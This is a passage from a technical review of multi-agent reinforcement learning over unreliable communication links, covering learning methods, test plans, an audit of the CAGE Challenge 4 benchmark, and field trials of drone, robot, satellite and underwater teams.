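Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints*, reduce this problem with base policy prediction. When agents communicate, they use what they know to predict how their policies will change, and collect data under those future policies in advance. For agent $i$, the predicted policy $k$ updates ahead is

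$$\tilde{\pi}_i^{\,t+k}(a) \propto \pi_i^{\,t}(a)\, e^{\eta k \hat{\ell}_i(a)},$$

where $\hat{\ell}_i(a)$ is the estimated average reward for action $a$ given what teammates currently do, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose turning left is worth 1, turning right is worth 0 and $\eta = 0.1$. Ten updates ahead, the formula predicts that a drone will turn left 73% of the time. If the real figure turns out to be 70%, data collected under the prediction gets weights between 0.88 and 1.39 for the same three teammates, instead of 0.22 to 2.74. The agents communicate again when their reward estimates have drifted too far or too many updates have passed.

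The guarantee covers potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its action alone. A team with a shared reward is one example. The agents need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$ to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where none can gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 1.7 times as many rounds, whereas an earlier method in Xiong and Singh's comparison would need eight times as many.

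An equilibrium can still be a poor result. Two robots that both leave the stretcher on the ground are in equilibrium, because neither gains by lifting alone. The guarantee also assumes that each agent's best action stays clearly better than its second best throughout training, and it weakens as that gap shrinks.

In a simulated game with three agents, base policy prediction with 10 communication rounds did as well as standard training that communicated in all 5,000 episodes. Xiong and Singh also added the method to MAPPO on two simple movement tasks and three StarCraft battles. With ten times the usual interval between communication rounds, the agents learned more slowly but ended up about as good, while ordinary MAPPO failed to learn in the comparisons at that interval. In the StarCraft battles, the long intervals began only once the team was winning 30% of the time, so early learning still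 relied on frequent communication.

The method suits a link that should be used sparingly better than a denied one, because the agents must be able to communicate when the algorithm requires it. To collect the data, the agents also have to act under untested predicted policies, which is a good reason to collect it in a simulator.

### Learning without a central trainer

Most methods described so far train agents centrally. In DG-MAPPO, from *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, each agent learns from its own observations and its neighbours' messages. DG-MAPPO builds on *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), which also had no central trainer but assumed every agent could observe the whole state.

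At each step, an agent turns its observation into a vector $h^i$ and sends it to its neighbours. It then combines the vectors it has, including its own, with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one:

$$\hat{h}^i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} h^j\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set containing agent $i$ and its neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each time the agents send their results on in another round, or hop, information travels one link further. If four drones A, B, C and D are in a line, A's information reaches D after three hops. Each agent trains its own policy and critic, which both take the final vector and the agent's own observation as input. The agents share a reward, or average their separate rewards by exchanging messages.

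If the agents trained their attention networks separately, they might come to represent the situation in incompatible ways. After each training update, every agent therefore averages its attention weights $\psi$ with its neighbours':

$$\psi^i \leftarrow \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \left(\psi^j - \eta g^j\right),$$

where $g^j$ is agent $j$'s gradient, the direction that increases its training loss. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between neighbours' final vectors.

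DG-MAPPO had the best win rate, or tied for it, in nine of ten StarCraft battles against three centrally trained methods. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Battle | DG-MAPPO | MAPPO | Best centrally trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units against six | 88.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| 25 units | 95.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ten mixed units (MMM2) | 98.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Six units against eight | 95.0 | 88.4 | 93.8 |

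Some of DG-MAPPO's leads over centrally trained teams are much smaller than the variation between runs. The figures for the centrally trained teams come from earlier publications, and those teams fought without exchanging messages, while DG-MAPPO's agents communicated throughout. The comparison shows that a team can learn well without a central trainer, but not that it would win if the link failed.

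With a shorter communication range, DG-MAPPO won 77% of the six-against-eight battles with one hop and 84% with six. In MMM2, it won 91% with one hop and 93% with ten. A single hop is therefore often enough, but even at the shorter range each agent was in contact with about half the team on average. The method also assumes that a chain of working links always joins any two agents. The ridge that separates A and B from C and D breaks that assumption. Each pair would average weights only between its own two agents, so the two pairs' attention networks would diverge.

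### Open problems in critical infrastructure

Some systems run for years and can't stop for retraining whenever conditions change. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue that decentralised learning suits power grids, water networks and traffic lights, because parts of the system can keep learning and working when others fail. Their position paper has no experiments, and it lists several problems that engineers would have to solve first.

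One problem is credit assignment, or working out whose actions caused a result. A set of traffic lights can shorten its own queue by releasing cars into a junction that is already full. This improves its local reward but makes the network worse. During an outage it can't observe the effect downstream, so it may learn to repeat the action. Ding and Pournaras suggest using the road layout to narrow down which junctions could have contributed, and having neighbouring junctions exchange short summaries of their rewards and intentions.

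They also want learning to be safe, timely and recoverable. When communication becomes unreliable, agents could make smaller policy updates, rely more on trusted local information or switch to conservative behaviour until they can coordinate again. These measures limit the damage from learning in isolation, but engineers can't use them to detect when two policies have become too different to work together.

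### What learning needs from the link

Ding and Pournaras call communication a bottleneck for learning itself, and sending network weights takes far more data than sending the vectors used for acting. If DG-MAPPO's vectors have 128 numbers, one layer of its attention network has $128 \times 256 + 128 = 32{,}896$ weights. At 32 bits a number, a vector for one step of acting takes 4,096 bits, while that layer's weights take just over a million. An underwater vehicle averaging 250 bits a second would need 16 seconds to send the vector and 70 minutes to send the weights once. A 12-second contact over the 9.6-kilobit radio would carry about a tenth of the weights.

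*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* acknowledges that central training needs less communication than its own method when every agent can reach the trainer directly. The method has the advantage when messages to a central trainer would have to pass through many relays.

Base policy prediction reduces the number of communication rounds, but in each round the agents share all their new data and their current policies. The number of samples per round grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ makes each round about four times as large. This suits a team that gets one long contact a day, but not drones that meet for 12 seconds at a time.

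| Approach | When it needs a link | What the agents send |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Never, for learning | Nothing |
| Log, then update together | After the mission | Full logs, then one new policy for everyone |
| Base policy prediction | In occasional rounds, when the algorithm calls for one | All new samples and current policies |
| DG-MAPPO | At every step and every update | Vectors, attention weights and sometimes rewards |

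## Testing a team before it is trusted with bad links

Engineers should test every policy before it flies, including one they have retrained on logs from earlier missions. A high average score isn't enough, because the task may never have needed communication, or good results on good links may hide disastrous ones during outages. A test plan that guards against both could run in this order:

1. Check what each agent can already observe, and whether a teammate's message could add anything.
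2. Train and score two baselines: a team that shares every observation and a team that shares none.
3. Draw a degradation curve, which plots team performance against how bad the link is.
4. Test link conditions that were absent from training.
5. Test long outages separately from high loss rates.
6. Count safety violations separately from reward.

### Whether the task needs communication

Before testing their prediction method MARO, Santos and colleagues compared teams that shared everything with teams that shared nothing on some standard benchmarks. These are average returns for teams trained with QMIX, with HearSee added for contrast:

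| Task | Own observations only | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSpread | −380.2 | −373.8 |
| Foraging, original version | 0.308 | 0.335 |
| Foraging, small map | 0.978 | 0.971 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −23.6 |

In the first three tasks, the differences are within the uncertainty of the measurements. SimpleSpread agents must cover a set of landmarks, and each already observes the positions of all landmarks and teammates. In the original foraging task, agents observe positions relative to themselves, so a teammate's observation is of little use. Santos and colleagues suspect that too little of the small map is out of view for sharing to matter. On a larger map with absolute positions, full sharing helped QMIX agents, so changing only the size of a map may create or remove the need to communicate.

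Robustness scores on tasks like SimpleSpread mean little because engineers can't use them to tell whether a policy copes very well with missing messages or ignores messages altogether. Either kind of policy will score the same at 100% message loss as at 0%.

The baselines for no sharing and full sharing depend on how well each team trained. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, measured both in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated contest between attackers and defenders on a computer network, with the attackers as the learning team. Under IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic, attackers averaged 1,436 points without sharing and 1,763 with full sharing. Under MAPPO, they averaged 990 and 2,110. Full sharing appears to be worth 327 points under IPPO and 1,120 under MAPPO.

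Whichever algorithm trained them, the best communicating team scored 2,110 and the best silent team 1,436, a gap of 674 points. The MAPPO gap is 446 points larger because its silent team trained badly. The choice of gap also affects how good a new method looks. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an agent asks one teammate about one part of the network and gets back the record of a single machine. With MAPPO, this method scored 1,941, which closes 85% of the MAPPO gap but only 75% of the gap between the best teams.

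### Drawing the degradation curve

To draw the curve, engineers hold everything except the link constant and run the team at several loss rates, including 0% and 100%. The two baselines show how good the results are at each end of the curve. If the team does worse than the silent baseline beyond some loss rate, the agents would do better to ignore their teammates' messages at those rates.

Suppose engineers test two policies for the search drones and record the percentage of missions in which the team finds the walker within an hour.

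| Loss rate between drones | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 90 | 75 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Policy B | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 65 |

An average over evenly spread loss rates, like the one in MARO's main experiments, rates the policies as equal. To choose between them, engineers should weight each point on the curve by how often they expect to meet that link:

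$$\bar{J}(\pi) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, J(\pi; \ell),$$

where $w_\ell$ is the expected share of missions with loss rate $\ell$. In an open valley where 70% of missions lose nothing and 30% lose a quarter of their messages, A finds the walker 93.5% of the time and B 69.4%. If jamming splits the missions evenly between 75% and 100% loss, A succeeds 32.5% of the time and B 61%.

If every mission has either 25% loss or complete silence, A is the better choice as long as fewer than about 35% are silent. That share is hard to forecast when an opponent controls it. The right-hand end of the curve should get most of the weight when the opponent is a capable jammer.

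### Unfamiliar links, long outages and safety

Engineers can hold some link conditions back from training, much as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the exercises. For the search team, these might include:

| Condition held back | What engineers should look for |
|---|---|
| Bursty loss at the same average rate as in training | Predictions that drift far from the real positions |
| One drone loses all its links while the others keep theirs | Teammates that wait for it or leave its strip unsearched |
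| Jamming from launch, with no first exchange of positions | Drones that choose the same strip at the start |
| A drone can receive but not transmit | Teammates that plan around its old position |
| Messages arrive late and out of order | An old position that replaces a newer one |
| A better link than any in training | Performance that falls when more messages arrive |

Long outages need their own test because links with the same loss rate can have outages of very different lengths. A team could pass a test with 10% random loss and still fail after a minute without communication.

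Imposing outages is better than waiting for a random link to produce them. Engineers can cut the link for 10, 30, 60 and 300 seconds and plot performance against outage length. The cuts should start at different moments, including the worst ones the engineers can think of, such as when two drones are converging. Each run should continue well after contact returns, since some teams may get through the outage but then fail to resolve their conflicting plans.

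The operator's link needs separate test runs. These mainly measure whether each drone starts its fallback behaviour on time and whether it exceeds its delegated authority before then.

Engineers should report safety results separately, because average returns barely reflected the collisions in Melcer and colleagues' place-swapping tests. For each link condition, they should record collisions, the closest approach between drones, boundary crossings and late fallbacks. Close approaches happen more often than collisions, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

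### CAGE Challenge 4

The benchmark CAGE Challenge 4 is easy to mistake for a communication test. It comes from TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, describes the benchmark's purpose as testing MARL on an organisation's network.

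TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five defenders each guard part of the base's network, and the attackers start from a contractor's undefended network. The defenders lose points when users can't work or an attacker disrupts a service. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases, each with its own rules about which zones may connect. During mission A, one operational zone disconnects from all the others, and the defenders lose 10 points instead of 1 each time local work fails there. The same changes apply to a second zone during mission B.

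These rules apply to ordinary network traffic. Defenders that can send each other eight-bit messages can do so regardless of what the firewalls block. The phases therefore test whether defenders adapt to new rules and priorities, but a standard CAGE 4 score does not measure how they cope with lost messages.

Some defenders send no messages. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that KEEP, a leading entry whose code is public, did not use the message channel. The researchers designed their own message format. Five bits mark whose networks suspicious activity has come from, two give the level of compromise in the sender's own network, and one indicates whether the sender is busy.

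To turn CAGE 4 into a test of bad links, engineers could first train some defenders with full sharing, some with only these messages and some with no communication. If the messages proved valuable, the engineers could delete them at a range of loss rates. Then they could cut off the defender of the isolated zone for the whole of mission A, when its mistakes are penalised most heavily.

Other tasks are designed so that agents need to communicate. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a firewall agent can observe only which parts of a simulated network it has blocked. It can't respond to a scan until a defender elsewhere detects the scan and alerts it. A degradation curve would be informative for this task, although the restriction on what the firewall agent observes may make communication more important than it would be on a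 real network.

### What the CAGE 4 audit found

CAGE 4 scores are also hard to compare. In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran the two defenders with public code and trained networks (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, 2026). Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. KEEP scored −191.34, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, against −129.53, so both published figures are reproducible.

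The audit also found that if an agent receives a new order before it has finished its current action, the simulator drops the new order without an error message. Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and restoring a machine takes five steps. If the dropped order was to restore a machine, the team still loses one point, a penalty that the challenge's reward tables don't list.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert check whether an agent is busy before they send it an order, so their published scores aren't lowered by penalties for orders that never ran. With the check switched off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 145.98, nearly all of it from these penalties. The busy signal is not among the observations described in TTCP's documentation, however, so a defender that relies on those observations has to keep track of its own actions.

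The fault matters even more for tests of outside control. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor that ordered agents to restore compromised machines. Against an attacker that concentrated on doing damage, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP's agents and 35.8% of those to H-MARL Expert's took effect, although no link had failed. A test of how lost orders affect these teams would have started from a "perfect" link on which about four in ten orders or more already had no effect. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the scores by 172.7 and 316.3 points respectively. A test log for the search drones should therefore record separately when the operator sent an order, when the drone received it and when the drone acted on it.

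Chance also affects the ranking. KEEP chooses its actions at random, and the official script doesn't fix the seed for those choices. When Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP policy four times on the same 100 simulated networks, two of the average scores differed by 14.9 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

The standard error of a 100-episode average for KEEP is about 6.3 points. If the top two entries vary as much, the standard error of the difference between them is about 8.9, and the gap would have to be roughly 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.65 points, each entry would need about 2,900 episodes. Testing both on the same networks would cut that only to about 2,600, because most of the variation comes from the policy's own choices. Castro and colleagues ran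 two episodes per comparison, which would give a standard error of about 45 points if their results varied as much as KEEP's.

So the leaderboard doesn't establish which of its top two entries is better. H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP is far too large to be chance. In a direct comparison the two were 50.89 points apart, and 40.3 of those points came from KEEP's larger penalty for restoring machines. H-MARL Expert is better on this scoring, but an organisation less concerned about restoring machines might see little difference between them.

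A claim that one training method beats another needs still more evidence. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training code, then retrained it three times from different random starting points. The results ranged from −316.72 to −189.97, so a new method could beat one of those runs by 100 points and lose to another. Published comparisons should therefore cover several training runs of each method. Rice and colleagues also ask authors to identify the exact trained network, the sampling and spread, the scoring rule, the attacker and how they counted actions. For a team that has to work over bad links, authors should also report the link model.

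### What simulation leaves out

Simulators often treat failures as independent, but one cause can produce several. A gully wall can block all of a drone's links, and a jammer can cut the links between drones, the operator's link and satellite positioning at the same time. Testing a team on one failure at a time leaves out these combinations.

Real radios also behave in ways that a simulation misses if it only marks each message as delivered or lost. For example, if a radio needs 20 seconds to rejoin its network, a five-second blockage becomes a 25-second outage. The radio may then deliver a queue of old messages all at once.

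In network emulation, engineers run the team's real software on separate computers and pass the messages through a program that delays, drops or reorders them. The Linux tool netem does this, and can also produce bursty loss from the Gilbert–Elliott model. Emulation can expose software that freezes while it waits for a reply, or a queue that fills up during an outage. Its realism depends on the loss pattern engineers supply, so a recording from the intended terrain is better than a guess.

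Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the drones' own computers, flight controllers and radios on a bench and feeds them simulated sensor data. Cables connect the radios through a channel emulator, a device that weakens and distorts their signals as distance and hills would. Engineers can also add jamming noise without disturbing anyone else's radio. They can check whether the onboard computer keeps up when it is hot and measure how long the radios take to reconnect. The test does not reproduce wind or the way a drone's body blocks its antenna when it banks.

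Bench tests run in real time, so they are too slow for the thousands of missions that a simulator can run. Engineers can run a few hundred identical missions on the bench and in the simulator, then compare the degradation curves. If the curves differ, the simulator's link model needs correcting before anyone relies on the simulated results.

Adaptive adversaries are the hardest part to reproduce. CAGE 4 ranks entries against one scripted attacker. When Rice and colleagues substituted the attacker that concentrated on damage, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, even though that attacker also followed fixed rules. A stronger test freezes the team and trains an opponent against it, as Zhao and colleagues did when they trained attackers against fixed defenders. For the search drones, the opponent could be a jammer that earns reward when the team fails and loses reward for each second it transmits.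 If the engineers retrain the team, they need to train a new jammer too. If the jammer finds no weakness, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the jammer may have trained badly.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

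$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Each failure during the test raises the number required.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

Engineers should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a team appear safer than it is. On one hardware bench, 2,995 half-hour missions would take about two months of continuous running, and the 29,956 needed for the next row of the table would take nearly two years. Most evidence about very rare failures therefore has to come from simulation, which can put an upper limit only on the rate of failures that the simulator can produce.

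The trials must also differ from one another. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's own evaluation script, when it ran 12 processes in parallel, could report 100 episodes of which at most 12 were distinct. They knew of no published score that had come from this mode. Such repetition would be a serious problem when testing for rare failures, because thousands of runs over a dozen hillsides provide little evidence of how a team would perform on a new one.

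The claim must also match the condition that causes the danger. Suppose collisions happen only in long outages, and one mission in 50 has a long outage. Then 3,000 ordinary missions without a collision include only about 60 long outages, enough to show that fewer than about 5% of long outages end in a collision. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do, engineers would have to impose about 3,000 long outages and see no collisions. If they retrain the policy afterwards, they have to start the count again.

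## What field trials and deployments have shown

Field trials rarely include enough missions to show that a failure is rare, but they can reveal causes of failure that engineers left out of a simulator. Four questions make very different trials easier to compare:

- Which link failed?
- What did the machines decide by themselves?
- Did people write the rules for those decisions, or did training produce them?
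- What did the trial measure?

A drone can use learned perception without learned decision making. For example, it may use a neural network to recognise a person in a picture, then follow an engineer's rule about what to do next. A successful flight by that drone is evidence that the recognition network works, but not that policies trained with MARL do.

### Military aircraft and swarms

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to deal with aircraft losing contact with their operators. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander set the objectives, and the aircraft kept sharing out tasks, searching for targets and responding to simulated air defences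 without live direction, even during long periods with no communications or satellite positioning.

In February 2019, DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme made four demonstration runs with six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even when communications were offline. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact with its operator reverted to its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE team could adapt together to a new threat.

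Neither announcement gives a success rate, a loss rate or the length of an outage. The aircraft apparently still exchanged some information with each other, so the tests mainly concerned the operator's link. An Air Force adviser described CODE's approach as "play-based tactics" that people can easily create for each mission, which suggests the coordination was hand-written. The Tigersharks had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA planned to equip, so position reports from the planned aircraft would go out of date much sooner.

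DARPA's OFFSET programme tested far larger groups and held its final exercise in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. A Northrop Grumman team brought 274 ground and air vehicles, and a single operator eventually commanded 174 of them at once, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected 600 of the markers that stood for people, bombs and other objects in about 20 minutes.

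These numbers show how many vehicles one person can direct over a working link. The operator's commands went through a central program that turned hand-written tactics into tasks for individual vehicles. The team acknowledges that the swarm can't be commanded if this program fails or can't reach the vehicles. At an earlier exercise, the team demonstrated a decentralised alternative from the company Heron Systems, in which vehicles auctioned tasks among themselves. A vehicle could take on work without a direct link to the operator's station, as long as it could reach another vehicle in the swarm.

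Another OFFSET team, CCAST, had 139 multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain that the vehicles communicated through a mobile-network base station, and that buildings and trees could block their line of sight to it. A central dispatcher relayed each vehicle's position to the others, so a vehicle that lost line of sight to the base station lost contact with both its operator and its teammates. Each vehicle planned its own route on board, which would let it continue towards a goal it had already received. The study examines congestion among the vehicles, not how well they performed without a link.

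### Robots underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge produced more detailed evidence about outages. Robots had to search tunnels, caves and a mock underground station for backpacks, mannequins representing survivors, and other objects. At the final event, in September 2021, only one person per team could direct the robots. Winding passages blocked the radio signals, so there was no need to simulate a bad link.

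Team CoSTAR's robots extended their own network by dropping relay radios as the signal weakened. Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *ACHORD*, report results from a limestone mine and from three days on the competition course:

| | Mine | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| Robots exploring | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Relay radios dropped | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
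| Longest time a robot could send nothing to base | 813 s | 49 s | 1,058 s | 98 s |
| Greatest distance from base with a connection | 173 m | 70 m | 86 m | 68 m |

On day 2, one robot could not send data to the base for more than half of the run. The robots followed hand-written rules for when to come back into range. A robot with more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data moved towards the nearest place with a strong signal and resumed exploring once the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes. If the backlog didn't shrink within a minute, the robot moved closer to the base. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), from the same team, describes another rule, under which a robot that had been out of range of the base for more than ten minutes retraced its steps until it regained contact.

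A limit on unsent data lets a robot keep exploring while it has found nothing new, and a time limit brings it back into range even if it has little to report, because it may need new orders. Neither rule helps a robot that can't move. When one of CoSTAR's robots got stuck out of range, another came close enough to relay its data, which the team would otherwise have lost.

Team MARBLE finished third at the final event with four robots that chose their own routes using a hand-written planner. The learned part was the detectors that spotted objects in camera images. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team scored 18 of the 40 objects in an hour. The human supervisor took over a robot five times after launch, and two of these interventions produced eight of the 18 points. Another failed because the link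 to a robot at the top of a staircase was intermittent.

The supervisor also scored five objects that the onboard detectors had missed but that appeared in the robots' video. The link therefore helped even a team designed to work without it. Longer outages would probably have lowered the team's score, although the robots could have kept exploring.

Other teams improved their communication links and also made their robots less dependent on them. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how an unreliable network held back the Australian team CSIRO Data61 at its first event. The team then prioritised autonomy and coordination among the robots over better radios. The winning team still invested in its network, and *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes walking and flying robots that laid their own relays.

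Robots can also arrange in advance when to meet. *MoRoCo* (2025) tested this with four ground robots in two teams, each with its own operator and short-range radios. The plan required the teams to make contact within 1,800 seconds, and they did so after 1,565. Only 8.6% of the teams' exploration overlapped. The software planned these meetings without a learned policy.

### Satellites and underwater vehicles

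NASA's Starling mission put four small satellites into orbit in July 2023. One experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, had them decide together which GPS signals to track in order to study electrons in the upper atmosphere. *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems* explains the decision method, which had no learned components. Each satellite combined its own estimate of each observation's value with the other satellites' estimates, then used an optimisation program to choose the best set of observations.

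Miller, Adams and colleagues (2024) report in *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* that only three of the four satellites took part, because a radio fault kept the fourth from receiving the software. During one test, the three had the same plan for 893 of 2,709 seconds, or about a third of the time. When their plans differed, they took an average of 2.04 seconds to agree again, and 46 seconds at worst, against a target of five minutes.

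Brief disagreements between satellites about which measurements to take do little harm, because the worst result is usually a duplicated or missed observation. They would matter more between drones trying to avoid each other, because two drones flying towards each other, each at ten metres per second, get 40 metres closer in two seconds.

The experiment mainly tested whether satellites could coordinate without instructions from the ground. The links between them were usually more than 90% reliable. Miller and colleagues call the network "almost too reliable" for testing how it relayed messages through a third satellite, and they had to switch off one of the middle satellite's two antennas to force a relay. During the mission's extension, the satellites repeatedly transferred 10-megabyte files despite 60-minute interruptions. This is good evidence that they can reconnect and resend data, but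 it doesn't show how well they make joint decisions during an hour without contact.

Underwater vehicles have far weaker links. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) gives typical acoustic data rates as roughly 10 to 100 bits per second, well below what the best modems can carry. It also describes an earlier fleet of underwater gliders that could not communicate with one another. Every two hours they surfaced and contacted a central computer, which calculated new destinations for the whole fleet. The gliders could follow simple plans through the two-hour outages because contact resumed on a known schedule.

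*Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a more recent fleet that can send 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits per second. A lead vehicle polls the others in turn for 28-byte status reports, while a person monitors the fleet through an acoustic beacon. With three other vehicles, the lead would receive a report from each at most once every 12 seconds, even if its requests took no time.

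Vehicles can also move to improve a link. In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), a leader measured the water to find a better depth for sound to travel, then ordered a follower to move. Software crashes ended the first trial before it produced any data. In the others, moving began to help when the vehicles were about a kilometre apart. The vehicles' changing orientation also affected reception, so depth wasn't the only cause of the differences. The method is limited because the order to move has to travel over the link that needs improving. A follower could avoid this if it were programmed to change depth after a set period of silence.

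### Ukraine and recent military tests

In Ukraine, jamming mainly disrupts the link between a drone and its pilot. Valle (2026) reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks helped them recognise objects and steer the last stretch to a target. This is evidence that learned perception and guidance help under jamming, but not that a learned policy can run a whole mission or coordinate a team.

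The fibre-optic drones described earlier stay connected to the pilot, so they don't need to make decisions alone unless the cable snags or breaks. A jammed radio link may recover in seconds, but a broken cable stays broken for the rest of the flight. A drone with no second link therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on regaining contact.

Cooperating drones have also been used in combat, on a much smaller scale than in the OFFSET trials. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones that decided among themselves when to strike. That count doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, or whether the drones could still coordinate when their links failed.

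In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target with the help of a map drawn by a person. If the report is accurate, the drone chose the target but still depended on information prepared by a person. The test involved one drone, so it provides no evidence about teams, and the successful strike doesn't by itself show that a communications link had failed.

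*Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał* (Łysoń, 2026) uses material from the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI to describe their flight test. Drones detected unfamiliar radio signals, analysed them and passed the results over a shared network. Shield AI's Hivemind software then marked out a safe zone and rerouted the drones that followed, without waiting for an operator.

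The account doesn't include the number of drones, the number of lost messages or the success rate. It also doesn't describe a lost link, and the drones that followed needed data from the first ones, so the test appears to have depended on working communication between them. The companies claim that software replaced some of the operator's decisions. Shield AI also suggests that Hivemind can coordinate a team during an outage, but this test doesn't support that claim.

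### Learned policies on real hardware

A full test of the methods in earlier sections would run MARL policies on several physical machines, have the machines exchange real messages, and record which messages failed to arrive. Such tests seem to be rare. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) observes that most studies of communication between learning agents are limited to simulators or specific tasks. The available hardware tests cover only parts of the problem.

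Policies from MARL can run on real robots. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) reports more than 200 runs on a laboratory's physical robots, with four learning algorithms and eight coordination tasks. The laboratory's system includes a safety filter of the barrier type described earlier, which may account for some of the safety in these runs. The study was about speeding up training and moving policies to hardware, not about poor communication links.

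Some teams with learned policies exchange no messages. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two small drones carried a load together, each running the same policy on board 250 times a second. They kept the load on course in a wind that averaged 3.5 metres per second. However, they relied on a link to a motion-capture system in the room for the positions of the load and the other drone, and that link wouldn't exist outside the laboratory.

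Other experiments removed a teammate instead of its messages. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) used two small drones to chase a third. Thirty steps into a 100-step trial, the experimenters disabled one pursuer, and the other continued the chase alone. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two policies after one of several load-carrying aircraft failed in flight. The policy that used only partial information kept control of the load. The policy that used full information caused such strong swinging that the failed aircraft repeatedly hit the ground. This fits the earlier finding that extra inputs can harm a policy's performance when they take values it never met in training, although losing an aircraft is different from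 losing communication with it.

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports hardware flights and message-loss tests separately. In the flights, a central computer estimated the drones' positions and gave each policy only local observations, to imitate decentralised execution. In the message-loss tests, a team of five drones had a safety rate of 76.2% under normal conditions, 72.4% when 2% of messages were missing and 61.4% when 5% were. A 5% loss rate is mild compared with the 90% in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A small error in the drones' distance sensors, with a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres, did more harm, lowering the safety rate to 52.6%.

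Slow movement can make a link seem better than it is. *LEARN* (2025) reduced how often eight small drones exchanged their positions, probably in simulation. The success rate stayed above 85% in a task where the drones had to swap places. The drones averaged less than one metre per second, so a five-second-old position report would usually be wrong by less than five metres, compared with up to 50 metres for the search drones.

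The clearest measurement of how a learned policy performs with real communication losses used a single drone. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) trained a policy to fly to the place where a given picture was taken. The policy ran on a workstation, which received video from the drone and sent commands back by radio. The drone succeeded in 84% of 25 indoor flights, even though 30.51% of video frames were dropped.

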